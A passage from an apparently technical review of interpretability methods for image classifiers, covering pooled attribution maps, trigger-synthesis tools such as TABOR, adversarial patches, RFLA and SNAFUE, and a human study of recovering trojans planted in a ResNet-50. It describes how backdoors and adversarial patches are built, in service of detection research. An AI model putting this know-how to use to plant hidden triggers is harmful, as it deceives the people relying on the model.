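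A simple average might not have revealed this cue. For each class, *Analyzing Classifiers* had divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. By this measure, "aeroplane" was among the classes where the deep network appeared to use the object's surroundings least. The two papers apparently used the same network, since they report identical scores for all 20 classes. If a network uses a cue in only some of the pictures, an average like this can hide it, while clustering can separate those pictures from the rest.

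Still, the padding is a single case. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report how many groups a person would have to look through to find one bad cue.

### Cues that change position

The horse tag ended up in two groups, probably because it appears in different places when portrait and landscape maps are resized to the same grid. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, not what the image shows there. A tag whose position varied widely between images could therefore end up in many small groups or in none.

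Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, show this with a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. The researchers added a black circle around the edge of some images, like the view through a microscope, and SpRAy found a group of these images. It did not find the rulers that often lie beside malignant lesions in this dataset, because the maps with rulers were scattered among the others. The images with rulers did form a group when the researchers clustered relevance scores from inside the network, keeping only the highest score for each internal feature and discarding its position in the image. However, rulers are a known problem in this dataset, so the researchers knew what to look for.

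*Segment Attribution Tables* deal with position in another way. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, James Hinns and David Martens use a second model to divide each picture into named segments, such as "mane" or "hooves". If $A$ is the attribution map and $M_i$ is a mask that equals 1 inside segment $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the segment's score is

$$\bar a_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\, A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}}$$

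The program ranks the segments in each picture by the absolute value of this score, then averages the ranks of segments that share a name. Hinns and Martens offer two ways to average. One uses only the pictures in which a segment occurs, so a rare cue can still rank high. The other ranks a segment last in any picture that lacks it, which can hide a rare cue.

They tested the method on networks that distinguish horses from zebras, after planting watermarks in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. At 25%, the watermark's average rank among the twelve segments was about 2.3, although accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks. When the watermark was most predictive, its rank was about 1.5 and the accuracy difference was 50 points. The tables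 therefore revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did, even though the watermark's position varied.

But Hinns and Martens supplied the segment names for this experiment. They started from a list suggested by ChatGPT and replaced "neck" with "watermark". They also computed the tables on test pictures that all had watermarks. The result therefore shows that the method can confirm a suspected cue with no fixed position, but not that it can find a cue nobody has thought of. The segmentation model can choose the segments itself, which would be a fairer test, but the watermark experiment didn't use this option.

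A second experiment comes closer to an unknown cue. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on pictures of actions that usually take place in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls, with one trained on more varied pictures. For climbing, diving and fishing, the first network gave less weight to the person and generally more to segments such as rock and water. An engineer who suspected nothing might well include "rock" in a list, but would be much less likely to include "hospital tag".

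### Comparing the pooled maps of several models

A pooled map may show that a model relies on, for example, the lower half of the face, but not whether it should. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, addresses this by comparing three models. The first is the model under inspection. The second is a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which a suspected attribute, such as sex, is roughly balanced across the labels. The third predicts the attribute itself.

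For each model, the program divides every map into the same regions, ranks the regions within each picture, and takes the median rank of each region over all pictures. This gives three lists of ranks, $R^{\text{test}}$, $R^{\text{ref}}$ and $R^{\text{attr}}$. The main measure is a partial correlation,

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(e^{\text{test}},\, e^{\text{attr}}\big)$$

where $e^{\text{test}}$ and $e^{\text{attr}}$ are what remains of the first and third lists after a linear regression on the reference list. A high value means that the inspected model departs from the reference model in the same regions as the attribute model does. OSCAR tests whether this correlation could be due to chance; it doesn't test a difference in accuracy or in attribution between the models.

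In one experiment, networks learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 faces, all but 50 of which were blond women or non-blond men. The partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for a ResNet-50 and about 0.85 for an InceptionV3. For chest X-rays with a similar link between fluid around the lungs and sex, it was 0.90 to 0.92 for the ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for the InceptionV3. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions in training to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. This decline is better evidence than the significance test, whose p-values are probably too small. The test shuffles the regions as if they were interchangeable, but neighbouring regions get similar values because the maps came from Grad-CAM, which for a ResNet-50 produces a coarse 7×7 grid that the program then enlarges.

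The marked regions did affect the face model's predictions. When the researchers weakened the internal signals from regions tied to gender and strengthened those from regions tied to the task, the ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they applied the same weights in the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%. The gain on chest X-rays was much smaller, from 25.9% to 30.3%.

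OSCAR requires a lot: attribute labels, a balanced training set, two additional models and roughly aligned images. But the user needs to know only the attribute, not what it looks like. If the engineer had X-rays from the tagged hospital, she could enter "hospital" as the attribute and use the comparison to show her the corner with the tag. The experiments on sex in chest X-rays were similar, because people can't easily see which features the networks use.

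Because OSCAR takes a median over all pictures, it works best when the cue stays in one place. Achara, Manickam and colleagues, who include four of OSCAR's developers, raise this objection in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026). They compute the partial correlation separately for each picture and record how much each region adds to it. They do the same for agreement with the reference model, which is meant to capture legitimate evidence. They then sort pictures with similar patterns into overlapping groups, usually eight.

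The groups did help locate the model's errors. In one group from the face data, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures. On all five datasets, the 20% of held-out pictures ranked riskiest using the groups contained clearly more than 20% of the errors.

It is less clear that the maps show where the cue is. If they do, covering the marked regions should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. Achara and colleagues covered an eighth of each picture, with these results for the group maps, in percentage points:

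| Dataset (attribute) | Model | Gap before | Change, cue regions covered | Change, random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (gender) | ResNet | 27.6 | +1.2 | +10.9 |
| Faces (gender) | ViT | 23.7 | +4.4 | +8.8 |
| Chest X-rays (sex) | ResNet | 41.4 | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays (sex) | ViT | 36.9 | −7.3 | +23.2 |
| Birds | ResNet | 24.2 | +1.7 | +35.1 |
| Birds | ViT | 41.6 | +0.9 | +12.3 |
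| Tissue slides (medical centre) | ResNet | 39.8 | +9.7 | +1.9 |
| Tissue slides (medical centre) | ViT | 31.6 | +7.9 | +4.3 |
| Skin lesions (data source) | ResNet | 25.0 | +2.2 | +15.2 |
| Skin lesions (data source) | ViT | 38.2 | −3.7 | −1.5 |

Covering the cue regions narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases, and in two of these, covering random regions narrowed it about as much. Covering cue regions usually did less harm than covering random ones, but this is weak evidence because the random masks could cover the object itself, while the cue masks largely avoided it. Achara and colleagues caution that covering parts of a picture can upset a network for unrelated reasons. Changing the signals inside the network worked better, narrowing the average gap in all ten cases by 0.1 to 12.8 points, but it also strengthened the signals from regions with legitimate evidence.

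The maps are also easy to misread, because a region gets a high score whether the inspected model and the attribute model both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. The user must still name the attribute in advance. Achara and colleagues suggest that other tools could first propose candidate attributes, which the user would then check one by one.

### Which limits remain

Pooling largely solves the problem of having too many maps to inspect. With SpRAy, the engineer would inspect a handful of groups for each of her five arthritis grades, without having to guess which image or grade to look at. She would still have to recognise the tag as a problem, and Pahde and colleagues note that an unusual group may also reflect a valid but rare way of reaching the answer. Apart from the researchers' own discovery of the padding, none of these papers reports a test in which people looked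 at pooled maps without already knowing about the cue.

SpRAy also depends on some images in a class lacking the cue. The horse tag stood out because four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. Adebayo and colleagues planted their cues in every training image of the target class. If the engineer's images all shared a cue in this way, their maps might all show the same pattern and form a single group. Pahde and colleagues likewise found that a dominant cue, such as a planted timestamp, may not appear as an outlier.

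The evidence is mixed for cues that have no location. Pahde and colleagues made some chest X-rays of enlarged hearts brighter, and SpRAy detected this easily, so a cue doesn't have to be a compact object to affect the grouping. Background blur might show up in the same way, but none of these papers tested it. A table of named segments could at most show that "background" matters, not that it is blurred. The tissue slides suggest that methods that mark regions can fail on cues without a location. The cue there is probably staining and scanner settings across the whole picture, and covering the marked regions widened the gap.

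If the cue is missing from all the available images, no attribution map can highlight it, however many are pooled. Without pictures containing the cue, SpRAy could not have formed a tag group, and a segment called "watermark" would have stayed empty. All the successes above came from datasets that contained the cue. The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained found traces of a cue in maps of images without it, but it needed many models with known flaws to learn from, and the engineer has only one model.

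## How do synthesis tools construct a trigger they have never been shown?

Training on a trigger changes the network's weights, so a synthesis tool can use the network to construct the trigger even when no available image contains it. For the fork trojan of 2023, Casper and colleagues used a pretrained detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, about one image in 1,500, and relabelled them as "cicada". Training on these labels made fork-like shapes raise the network's cicada score. A synthesis tool can start from pure noise and use the derivatives of that score to adjust the image so that the score rises. If making a streak slightly more like the prong of a fork raises the score, the next step strengthens the streak.

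Forks are only one of the things that raise the cicada score. Real cicadas raise it too, since the network also learned the legitimate class, and so do patterns that mean nothing to people. The fork is also not a very strong trigger, since the network labels only 30.8% of validation pictures with forks as cicadas. A useful method therefore has to steer the search towards the fork and make it recognisable.

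Casper and colleagues compared nine methods, seven from earlier papers and two of their own. Every method starts from a known target class. The researchers generally made 100 images per method and trojan and kept the 10 that scored best on the method's own loss. These may not be the images that look most like the trigger, such as a fork.

### Feature visualization

Four of the nine methods are forms of feature visualization, each combining a choice of which neuron to maximise with a choice of how to represent the image.

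The obvious neuron to maximise is the output for the target class, $S_{\text{cicada}}(x)$. Maximising it may produce an image of forks, cicadas or a mixture of both.

The alternative is to visualise neurons in the penultimate layer that feed the target class. In a ResNet-50, the class score depends on their activations $a_j$ through a linear rule:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

Casper and colleagues passed validation images through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and selected the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target score most on average. Doubling $a_j$ adds $w_{cj}a_j$ to the score, so this procedure ranks the neurons by $w_{cj}\,\bar a_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the mean activation over the validation images.

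Ranking neurons by that mean can miss rare triggers. Suppose that one neuron responds only to forks, with an activation of 3 in one image out of 1,500 and a weight of 0.5. Its average contribution is 0.001. A neuron unrelated to forks, with an activation of 0.4 in every image and a weight of only 0.01, contributes 0.004 and ranks higher. Real neurons are rarely this selective or this constant, but the rule does favour neurons that are often active. Casper and colleagues give two other reasons why inner neurons were less helpful than the output neuron: networks usually recognise a feature through a pattern across many neurons, and many of the selected neurons show features irrelevant to the trojan.

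The second choice is how to represent the image. The *Fourier* form, which Casper and colleagues took from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), writes it as a sum of sine and cosine waves and adjusts the strength of each wave. In matrix notation, $x = FDz$, where $z$ holds the adjustable numbers, the columns of $F$ are the waves, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of fixed factors, one per wave. A step of plain gradient ascent on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the image by

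$$\Delta x = \eta\, F D^2 F^\top\, \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

If all the factors were 1, $FD^2F^\top$ would be the identity matrix, and the search would take exactly the same steps as a search over pixels. The prior therefore comes from the factors, not the waves alone. Lucent, the software library used in the benchmark, makes the factors smaller for finer waves, so coarse structure grows faster than fine speckle. This prior contains no information about objects, and it may even make a fork harder to synthesize, because its thin prongs need fine waves.

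The second form uses a *compositional pattern-producing network*, or CPPN. (The benchmark paper expands the C as "convolutional", apparently by mistake.) This is a small network $g_\varphi$ that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so that $x(u,v) = g_\varphi(u,v)$. As *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (2018) explains, the search adjusts the weights of this small network instead of the pixels:

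$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi S_c(x_\varphi)$$

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) treats both forms as examples of a general approach, in which any process can generate the image if the program can differentiate through it. A CPPN tends to give neighbouring pixels similar colours because their coordinates are almost the same, so its images usually have clean curves and areas of even colour. A fork, with a few parallel strips joined to a handle, should be easy for a CPPN to draw.

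Neither form restricts the size or position of the trigger, because the search controls the whole image. But neither includes a background picture, and some triggers work only against a particular background. For one of the trojans, the researchers trained the network to label a wallet as an orangutan when a green star is present, but to ignore the star on other objects. An image that maximises "orangutan" on its own may have no star in it.

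### TABOR: a mask and four penalties

TABOR comes from computer security. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, consider a user who has downloaded a network from an untrusted developer and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. Their search looks for a mask $M$, which gives the shape and position of the trigger, and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives its colours. Inserting the trigger into an ordinary image $x$ produces

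$$x_t = x \odot (1-M) + \Delta \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a set of ordinary images $x_i$ and a target class $y_t$, TABOR then solves

$$\min_{M,\Delta}\; \sum_i L\big(f(x_i \odot (1-M) + \Delta \odot M),\, y_t\big) + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The first term on its own is the approach of an earlier method, Neural Cleanse, apart from that method's simpler penalty on size. It always produces some answer, even for a network without a backdoor, for example a mask so large that it repaints most of the picture. Guo and colleagues looked at the wrong answers they got for a traffic-sign network and designed a penalty against each kind:

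- $R_1$ penalises large masks, as well as any colour in $\Delta$ outside the mask.
- $R_2$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages scattered masks.
- $R_3 = \lambda_5 L\big(f(x \odot (1-M)),\, y_{\text{true}}\big)$ requires the network to recognise the picture after the masked area has been blanked out. A mask that covers the traffic sign itself fails this test.
- $R_4 = \lambda_6 L\big(f(M \odot \Delta),\, y_t\big)$ requires the trigger to produce the target class by itself, on a black background. This is meant to trim away pixels that surround the trigger but don't contribute.

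The last penalty, $R_4$, is reasonable for the fork, which should push the network toward "cicada" on any background. It is wrong for the green star, because the network has learned to ignore stars without wallets. Casper and colleagues' short description of their adaptation mentions only penalties on size and norm, but if they kept $R_4$, it would have steered the search away from the true trigger in such cases.

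TABOR also makes stronger assumptions about the trigger than the other methods. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, because an attacker would not want to cover the main object. These assumptions don't fit a trigger such as a fork in a photograph, which can lie anywhere and at any angle.

According to Casper and colleagues, the original experiments recovered "few-pixel" trojans but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Guo and colleagues planted triggers of up to 100×100 pixels in 224×224 ImageNet pictures, covering up to a fifth of the area, and used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the recovered mask overlapped the true one. TABOR scored between 0.44 and 0.96 for black squares, with one of the best results for an 80×80 square, but between 0.02 and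 0.42 for Firefox logos of the same sizes.

The logo results also show that synthesis can recover only a small part of a trigger. For the largest logo in the bottom-left corner, 95% of the area that TABOR marked lay inside the true trigger, but it covered only 9% of that trigger. A fragment was probably enough to set off the trojan, and the penalty on size then discouraged the search from adding the rest. A fragment may satisfy a security analyst who wants to know whether a backdoor exists, but it is much less useful to someone who has to identify the trigger, for example by recognising a fork from the tip of one prong.

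TABOR does have an answer to a problem that the other methods leave to the user, which is that she may not know the target class. The program runs the search for every class and computes a score for each result:

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert T\rVert_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(T)}{d(d-1)} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\text{att}} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\text{crop}} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $T$ marks the trigger's non-zero pixels in a $d \times d$ image, and $s$ measures how scattered they are. The three accuracies are how often the trigger produces the target class, how often the network recognises the picture without the masked area, and how often the trigger's important pixels are enough on their own. A low $A$ means a small, compact and effective trigger, and the program looks for a class whose score is an outlier. Guo and colleagues had 43 traffic signs or 50 ImageNet classes to compare, but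 the engineer with the knee X-rays has only five grades, a weak basis for calling one of them an outlier.

The user needs ordinary images from the same source as the training data, and computing $R_3$ also requires their correct labels. Guo and colleagues assume that the user sees only the network's output probabilities, but they solve the problem by gradient descent, which normally requires the weights.

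### Adversarial patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) uses essentially the patch objective given earlier, adding random rotation and resizing, and does not learn a mask. Random placement rules out patterns that work in only one spot, so the method assumes that the trigger is local but not that it sits in a corner.

In 2017, Brown and colleagues synthesized a patch to attack image classifiers. Printed as a sticker, it changed a network's classification of a photograph from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They suggest this is because training photographs often contain several objects but have only one label, so the network learns to identify the most salient one, and a synthetic patch can be more salient than any real object.

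For someone who wants to find a trigger, that strength is inconvenient. If some strange pattern raises the cicada score more than a fork does, the search will prefer the strange pattern. Casper and colleagues started from random pixels and added a penalty on total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{i,j} \big(|p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j}|\big)$$

which makes the patch smoother. A smooth patch can still fail to depict anything.

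Background pictures give this method an advantage over feature visualization, because the researchers can choose them to suit the trojan. For the fork, which works in any photograph, they drew the backgrounds at random from all classes. For the green star they used only wallets, so the search could find something that turns a *wallet* into an orangutan. (TABOR and the generator-based methods below received the same backgrounds.)

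Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, give an example of how much the background can matter. They made patches that cause a network to classify bees as flies, and saw coloured balls in the patches. The balls suggested traffic lights, so they pasted a real traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". Images made by maximising the "fly" output alone showed only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light.

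### Patches from a generator

Those bee patches did not come from a search over pixels. Casper and colleagues had used BigGAN, a generator that its developers trained to produce ImageNet-like photographs, and adjusted the activations inside it. The benchmark calls this method *RFLA-Perturb*, where RFLA stands for robust feature-level adversaries. Split the generator into its earlier layers $G_1$ and its later layers $G_2$. For an input $h$, the patch is

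$$p(\delta) = G_2\big(G_1(h) + \delta\big)$$

and the search looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(f(\mathrm{paste}(p(\delta), x, t, l)),\, y_t\big)\Big] + R\big(p(\delta)\big)$$

where $x$ is a background picture, $t$ a random transformation such as a rotation or blur, and $l$ a random position. The researchers also adjusted $h$ slightly because this gave better results.

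The search can change the input to the generator's later layers, which matters because a search over BigGAN's own inputs would have no direct way to specify a fork. Those inputs include an ImageNet class, and "fork" is not one, since Casper and colleagues chose the natural triggers from outside the list. But ImageNet photographs do contain forks, which is how the researchers could plant the trojan. The later layers may have learned to draw prongs and shiny metal as parts of other scenes, and changing the input to those layers can bring those parts out.

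In the 2021 experiments, the generator made the patches stronger, even though it restricts what the search can produce. The researchers made 250 patches with each of seven variants of the method. The variant that worked directly on pixels, without the generator or the extra penalties described next, raised the classifier's confidence in the target class least. This may be because a small step inside a generator can change a whole shape at once, while a search over pixels has to build the shape piece by piece.

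The generator makes the patch easier to recognise, but it doesn't prevent the patch from simply showing a cicada. For this, Casper and colleagues proposed a set of "disguise" penalties:

$$R(p) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(p) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}}\big(D(p)\big) + \lambda_3 H\big(f'(p)\big) - \lambda_4 L\big(f'(p),\, y_t\big)$$

$D$ is a network that distinguishes real photographs from generated ones, $f'$ is a classifier, and $H$ is the entropy of its output, which is low when the classifier is confident of one class. The penalties after the smoothness term favour a patch that looks real, that resembles some definite object, and that $f'$ does not classify as the target class.

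The choice of $f'$ matters when the flaw is a trojan. A separate classifier should not classify a fork as a cicada, so the last term would penalize insects but not forks. The 2021 paper allows $f'$ to be the network under inspection, though its own experiments used separately trained classifiers. If $f'$ were the trojaned network, it would classify a clear fork as a cicada, and the penalty would drive the search away from the true trigger. The benchmark's description of RFLA-Perturb mentions "regularization" but doesn't specify whether it included these terms.

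Even a patch that looks like a definite object can mislead. One of the 2021 patches targeted the class "pufferfish" but clearly depicted a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But the crane had the colouring of a pufferfish, which the researchers suspect becomes more prominent when the patch is small. It might therefore be wrong to conclude that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish, so the researchers tested their interpretations by pasting in photographs of real objects.

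*RFLA-Gen*, one of the two methods new in 2023, finetunes the generator's weights $\theta$ and leaves its activations free to vary with the input. In the same notation, this amounts to

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{h,x,t,l}\Big[L\big(f(\mathrm{paste}(G_\theta(h), x, t, l)),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

plus any penalties. RFLA-Perturb has to run a new search for every patch. Here a single round of training produces a generator that can make any number of patches from new inputs $h$, so the user can quickly sample many and screen them. Casper and colleagues report that the patches look different from those of RFLA-Perturb. There may be a cost, since finetuning can change the very weights that made the generator's pictures look natural. The objective also contains nothing that forces different inputs to give different patches.

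### SNAFUE: from a synthetic patch to a photograph

The last method uses synthesis to search a library of real pictures. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced it as SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings). Real pictures are meant to avoid the problems with synthetic ones mentioned earlier, which are hard to describe and may work through hidden patterns. For the fork, the procedure runs as follows:

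1. Train 30 synthetic patches for the class "cicada", using a version of RFLA-Perturb, and keep the 10 that work best.
2. Pass these 10 and the 265,457 natural pictures in the library through the trojaned network, and record the activations in its penultimate layer. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, its *embedding*.
3. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural picture and every synthetic patch.
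5. Discard natural pictures for which the network ranks "cicada" among its ten most likely classes. From the rest, take the 300 with the highest similarity to any of the synthetic patches.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source images, and keep the 10 that raise the probability of "cicada" most.

The weighting is meant to pick out what the synthetic patches have in common. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over the 10 patches. The feature gets the weight

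$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j + \epsilon}\right)$$

with a small $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. If all 10 patches activate a feature for parallel prongs to about the same degree, its weight is close to 1. A feature for some background colour that appears in only two of them gets a weight of 0. For a natural picture with embedding $u$ and a synthetic patch with embedding $v_i$, the similarity is then

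$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v_i) = \frac{u \cdot (w \odot v_i)}{\lVert u\rVert\, \lVert w \odot v_i\rVert}$$

The length $\lVert u\rVert$ includes everything the natural picture activates, so a fork on a plain tablecloth should score higher than the same fork in a crowded dinner scene.

A second weight is supposed to give more influence to synthetic patches that fooled the network more. If $\delta_i$ is the average increase in target-class confidence that patch $i$ causes, the method multiplies that patch's whole embedding by

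$$h_i = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}}$$

As written, this weighting has almost no effect, because cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, and multiplying the embedding by a positive number changes only its length. The weight affects only the least successful patch, whose $h_i$ is 0.

SNAFUE takes less computation than pasting every library picture into the source images. It embeds the library once, and each new target class then requires only new synthetic patches. In the 2022 experiments, training those patches took most of the time, but using anywhere from 4 to 64 of them gave similar results, which Casper and colleagues attribute to redundancy. They also note that if the patches all resemble each other, the search may miss a second weakness.

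Whether SNAFUE has already been shown the trigger depends on its image library, which consists mostly of ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet and collections of surfaces and textures. The 2022 paper also lists four trojan triggers. The 2023 paper omits them but gives the same total number of images. Neither list adds up to that total, and the 2022 entries come to 245,457, which is 20,000 short. The triggers were probably not in the library for the main test, because the 2023 appendix describes a separate run that included the four patch triggers. In that run, SNAFUE placed the true trigger among its final 10 pictures in only two of the four cases.

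The filter in step 5 may explain the two misses. It is meant to remove real pictures of the target class, but the network might also assign a trigger shown by itself to that class. Two of the four patch trojans, the smiley emoji and the clownfish, work on any image, so the filter might remove their triggers. The green star and the strawberry work only on one source class, and the network has learned not to respond to them in other images. This explanation would fit two successes out of four, but the paper doesn't identify which two triggers SNAFUE recovered.

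The library almost certainly contained the fork trigger. It includes the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. One training image in 1,500 was relabelled because it contained a fork, and if forks are equally common in the validation pictures, about 33 of them show one clearly. SNAFUE had no labels marking these pictures, so it still had to find them among a quarter of a million others. The filter may have made this harder by discarding the pictures in which the network most strongly associated the fork with cicadas.

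### What each method assumes and needs

Beyond the model and a target class, the nine methods have different requirements:

| Method | What the search adjusts | Triggers it favours | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, target neuron | Strengths of waves | Coarse patterns of any size | Nothing |
| CPPN, target neuron | Weights of a small drawing network | Clean shapes of any size | Nothing |
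| Fourier or CPPN, inner neurons | As above | As above, if a selected neuron responds to them | Ordinary images to select neurons |
| TABOR | Mask and colours | Small, compact, in one place away from the main object | Ordinary images with labels |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels of a patch | Local and fairly smooth | Ordinary images |
| RFLA-Perturb | Activations inside a generator | Local, made of things the generator can draw | Ordinary images and a generator |
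| RFLA-Gen | Weights of a generator | The same, probably less strictly | Ordinary images and a generator |
| SNAFUE | Choice of pictures from a library | Local and similar to something in the library | Ordinary images, a generator and a library |

Most of these methods are better suited to a localized trigger, such as a fork, than to one that covers the whole image. Four of the trojans in the benchmark are triggered when style transfer gives the whole image a texture, such as jellybeans or wood grain. A synthesized patch can show only a sample of that texture. For these trojans, Casper and colleagues replaced TABOR's learned mask with a uniform one and relaxed the method's penalties.

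The engineer with the knee X-rays could run the two target-neuron methods with only the model. For the patch methods, she could use her own untagged X-rays as backgrounds, but a suitable generator would be harder to find. BigGAN was trained on everyday photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect it to draw a hospital tag as it appears on an X-ray. A generator trained on X-rays would be a better match, but it would have no tags to learn from if all those X-rays came from hospitals that don't use them. It would be easier to add pictures of letters, markers and metal tokens to SNAFUE's library, though she would do so only if it occurred to her that something like that might be the cue.

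## How often do synthesised images lead people to the planted trigger?

In the 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues, people picked the right trigger 47% of the time when shown synthesised images from RFLA-Perturb, the best single method, and 49% of the time when shown images from all nine methods together. They chose from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The proportion of participants who chose correctly ranged from none to all, depending on the method and the trigger.

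### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues planted all the trojans in a single ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They finetuned it for two passes over the training set, after altering a small part of the data. There are four trojans of each type:

- *Patch*: the researchers pasted a 64×64 picture at a random position into one in every 3,000 training images, which measure 224×224. They varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges of the patch, so that the network could not simply learn to respond to sharp edges.
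- *Style*: they used style transfer to give one in every 3,000 images the look of, for example, jaguar fur.
- *Natural feature*: they relabelled about one in every 1,500 images, all of which already contained the object.

Half of the patch and style trojans work only on images of one source class. To teach the network this, the researchers paired every relabelled image with an image from another class that had the same trigger but kept its correct label. Finetuning lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points, which an engineer would be unlikely to notice without the original network for comparison.

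The success rate below is how often the trigger produces the target class on validation images. The last two columns show the share of people who identified the trigger.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate | Best single method | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 97% (CPPN, target neuron) | 70% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% | 93% (RFLA-Perturb) | 73% |
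| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% | 73% (CPPN, target neuron) | 55% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% | 69% (RFLA-Gen) | 35% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 35% (Fourier, target neuron) | 12% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% | 43% (RFLA-Gen) | 4% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% | 45% (TABOR) | 7% |
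| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% | 26% (RFLA-Perturb) | 7% |
| Fork | Natural | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% | 98% (RFLA-Perturb) | 88% |
| Apple | Natural | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% | 97% (SNAFUE) | 94% |
| Sandwich | Natural | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% | 100% (RFLA-Gen) | 96% |
| Donut | Natural | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 86% (RFLA-Gen) | 45% |

### What people recognised

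The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one for all nine together, with 100 different people in each. In the single-method surveys, participants saw 10 images per trojan and chose what the images reminded them of. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural features. To make the task moderately difficult, the researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. They also included a question with an obvious answer to identify people who weren't paying attention, and discarded those people's responses.

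Averaging the scores within each type gives the following results:

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
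| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The style trojans account for much of the failure to reach 50%. Without them, RFLA-Perturb would average 65% and the combination about 70%. But a user doesn't know in advance whether the flaw in her model is an object or a texture, so the overall score should include the style trojans.

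People recognised the natural features most often, even though these trojans have by far the lowest success rates. The style trojans work almost every time, but hardly anyone recognised them. So the strength of a trigger's effect on the network doesn't determine whether people can identify it. This is mildly encouraging for spurious correlations that arise by accident, which may be weaker than trojans. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a pasted patch always covers about 8% of the picture, while a fork in a photograph may be small or half hidden, which could lower its success rate. Casper and colleagues also poisoned twice as many images for each natural feature.

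The image prior seems to matter more than the strength of the trojan. Only the three methods that use a generator, RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, did well overall on natural-feature triggers. Their generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, which include many sandwiches and apples. The adversarial patch method, which optimises pixels directly, led people to the fork trigger 90% of the time, but to the other three natural-feature triggers only 1%, 3% and 6% of the time.

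For patches, the best method was the CPPN with the target neuron, which needs only the model and a target class. It led people to the smiley emoji 97% of the time, the clownfish 75% and the green star 73%. The star result is surprising because the network should respond to the star only in pictures of wallets, and this method uses no background pictures. The network may have learned the restriction imperfectly, so that a star on its own still raises the orangutan score a little. The method led people to the strawberry, which has a similar restriction, only 1% of the time.

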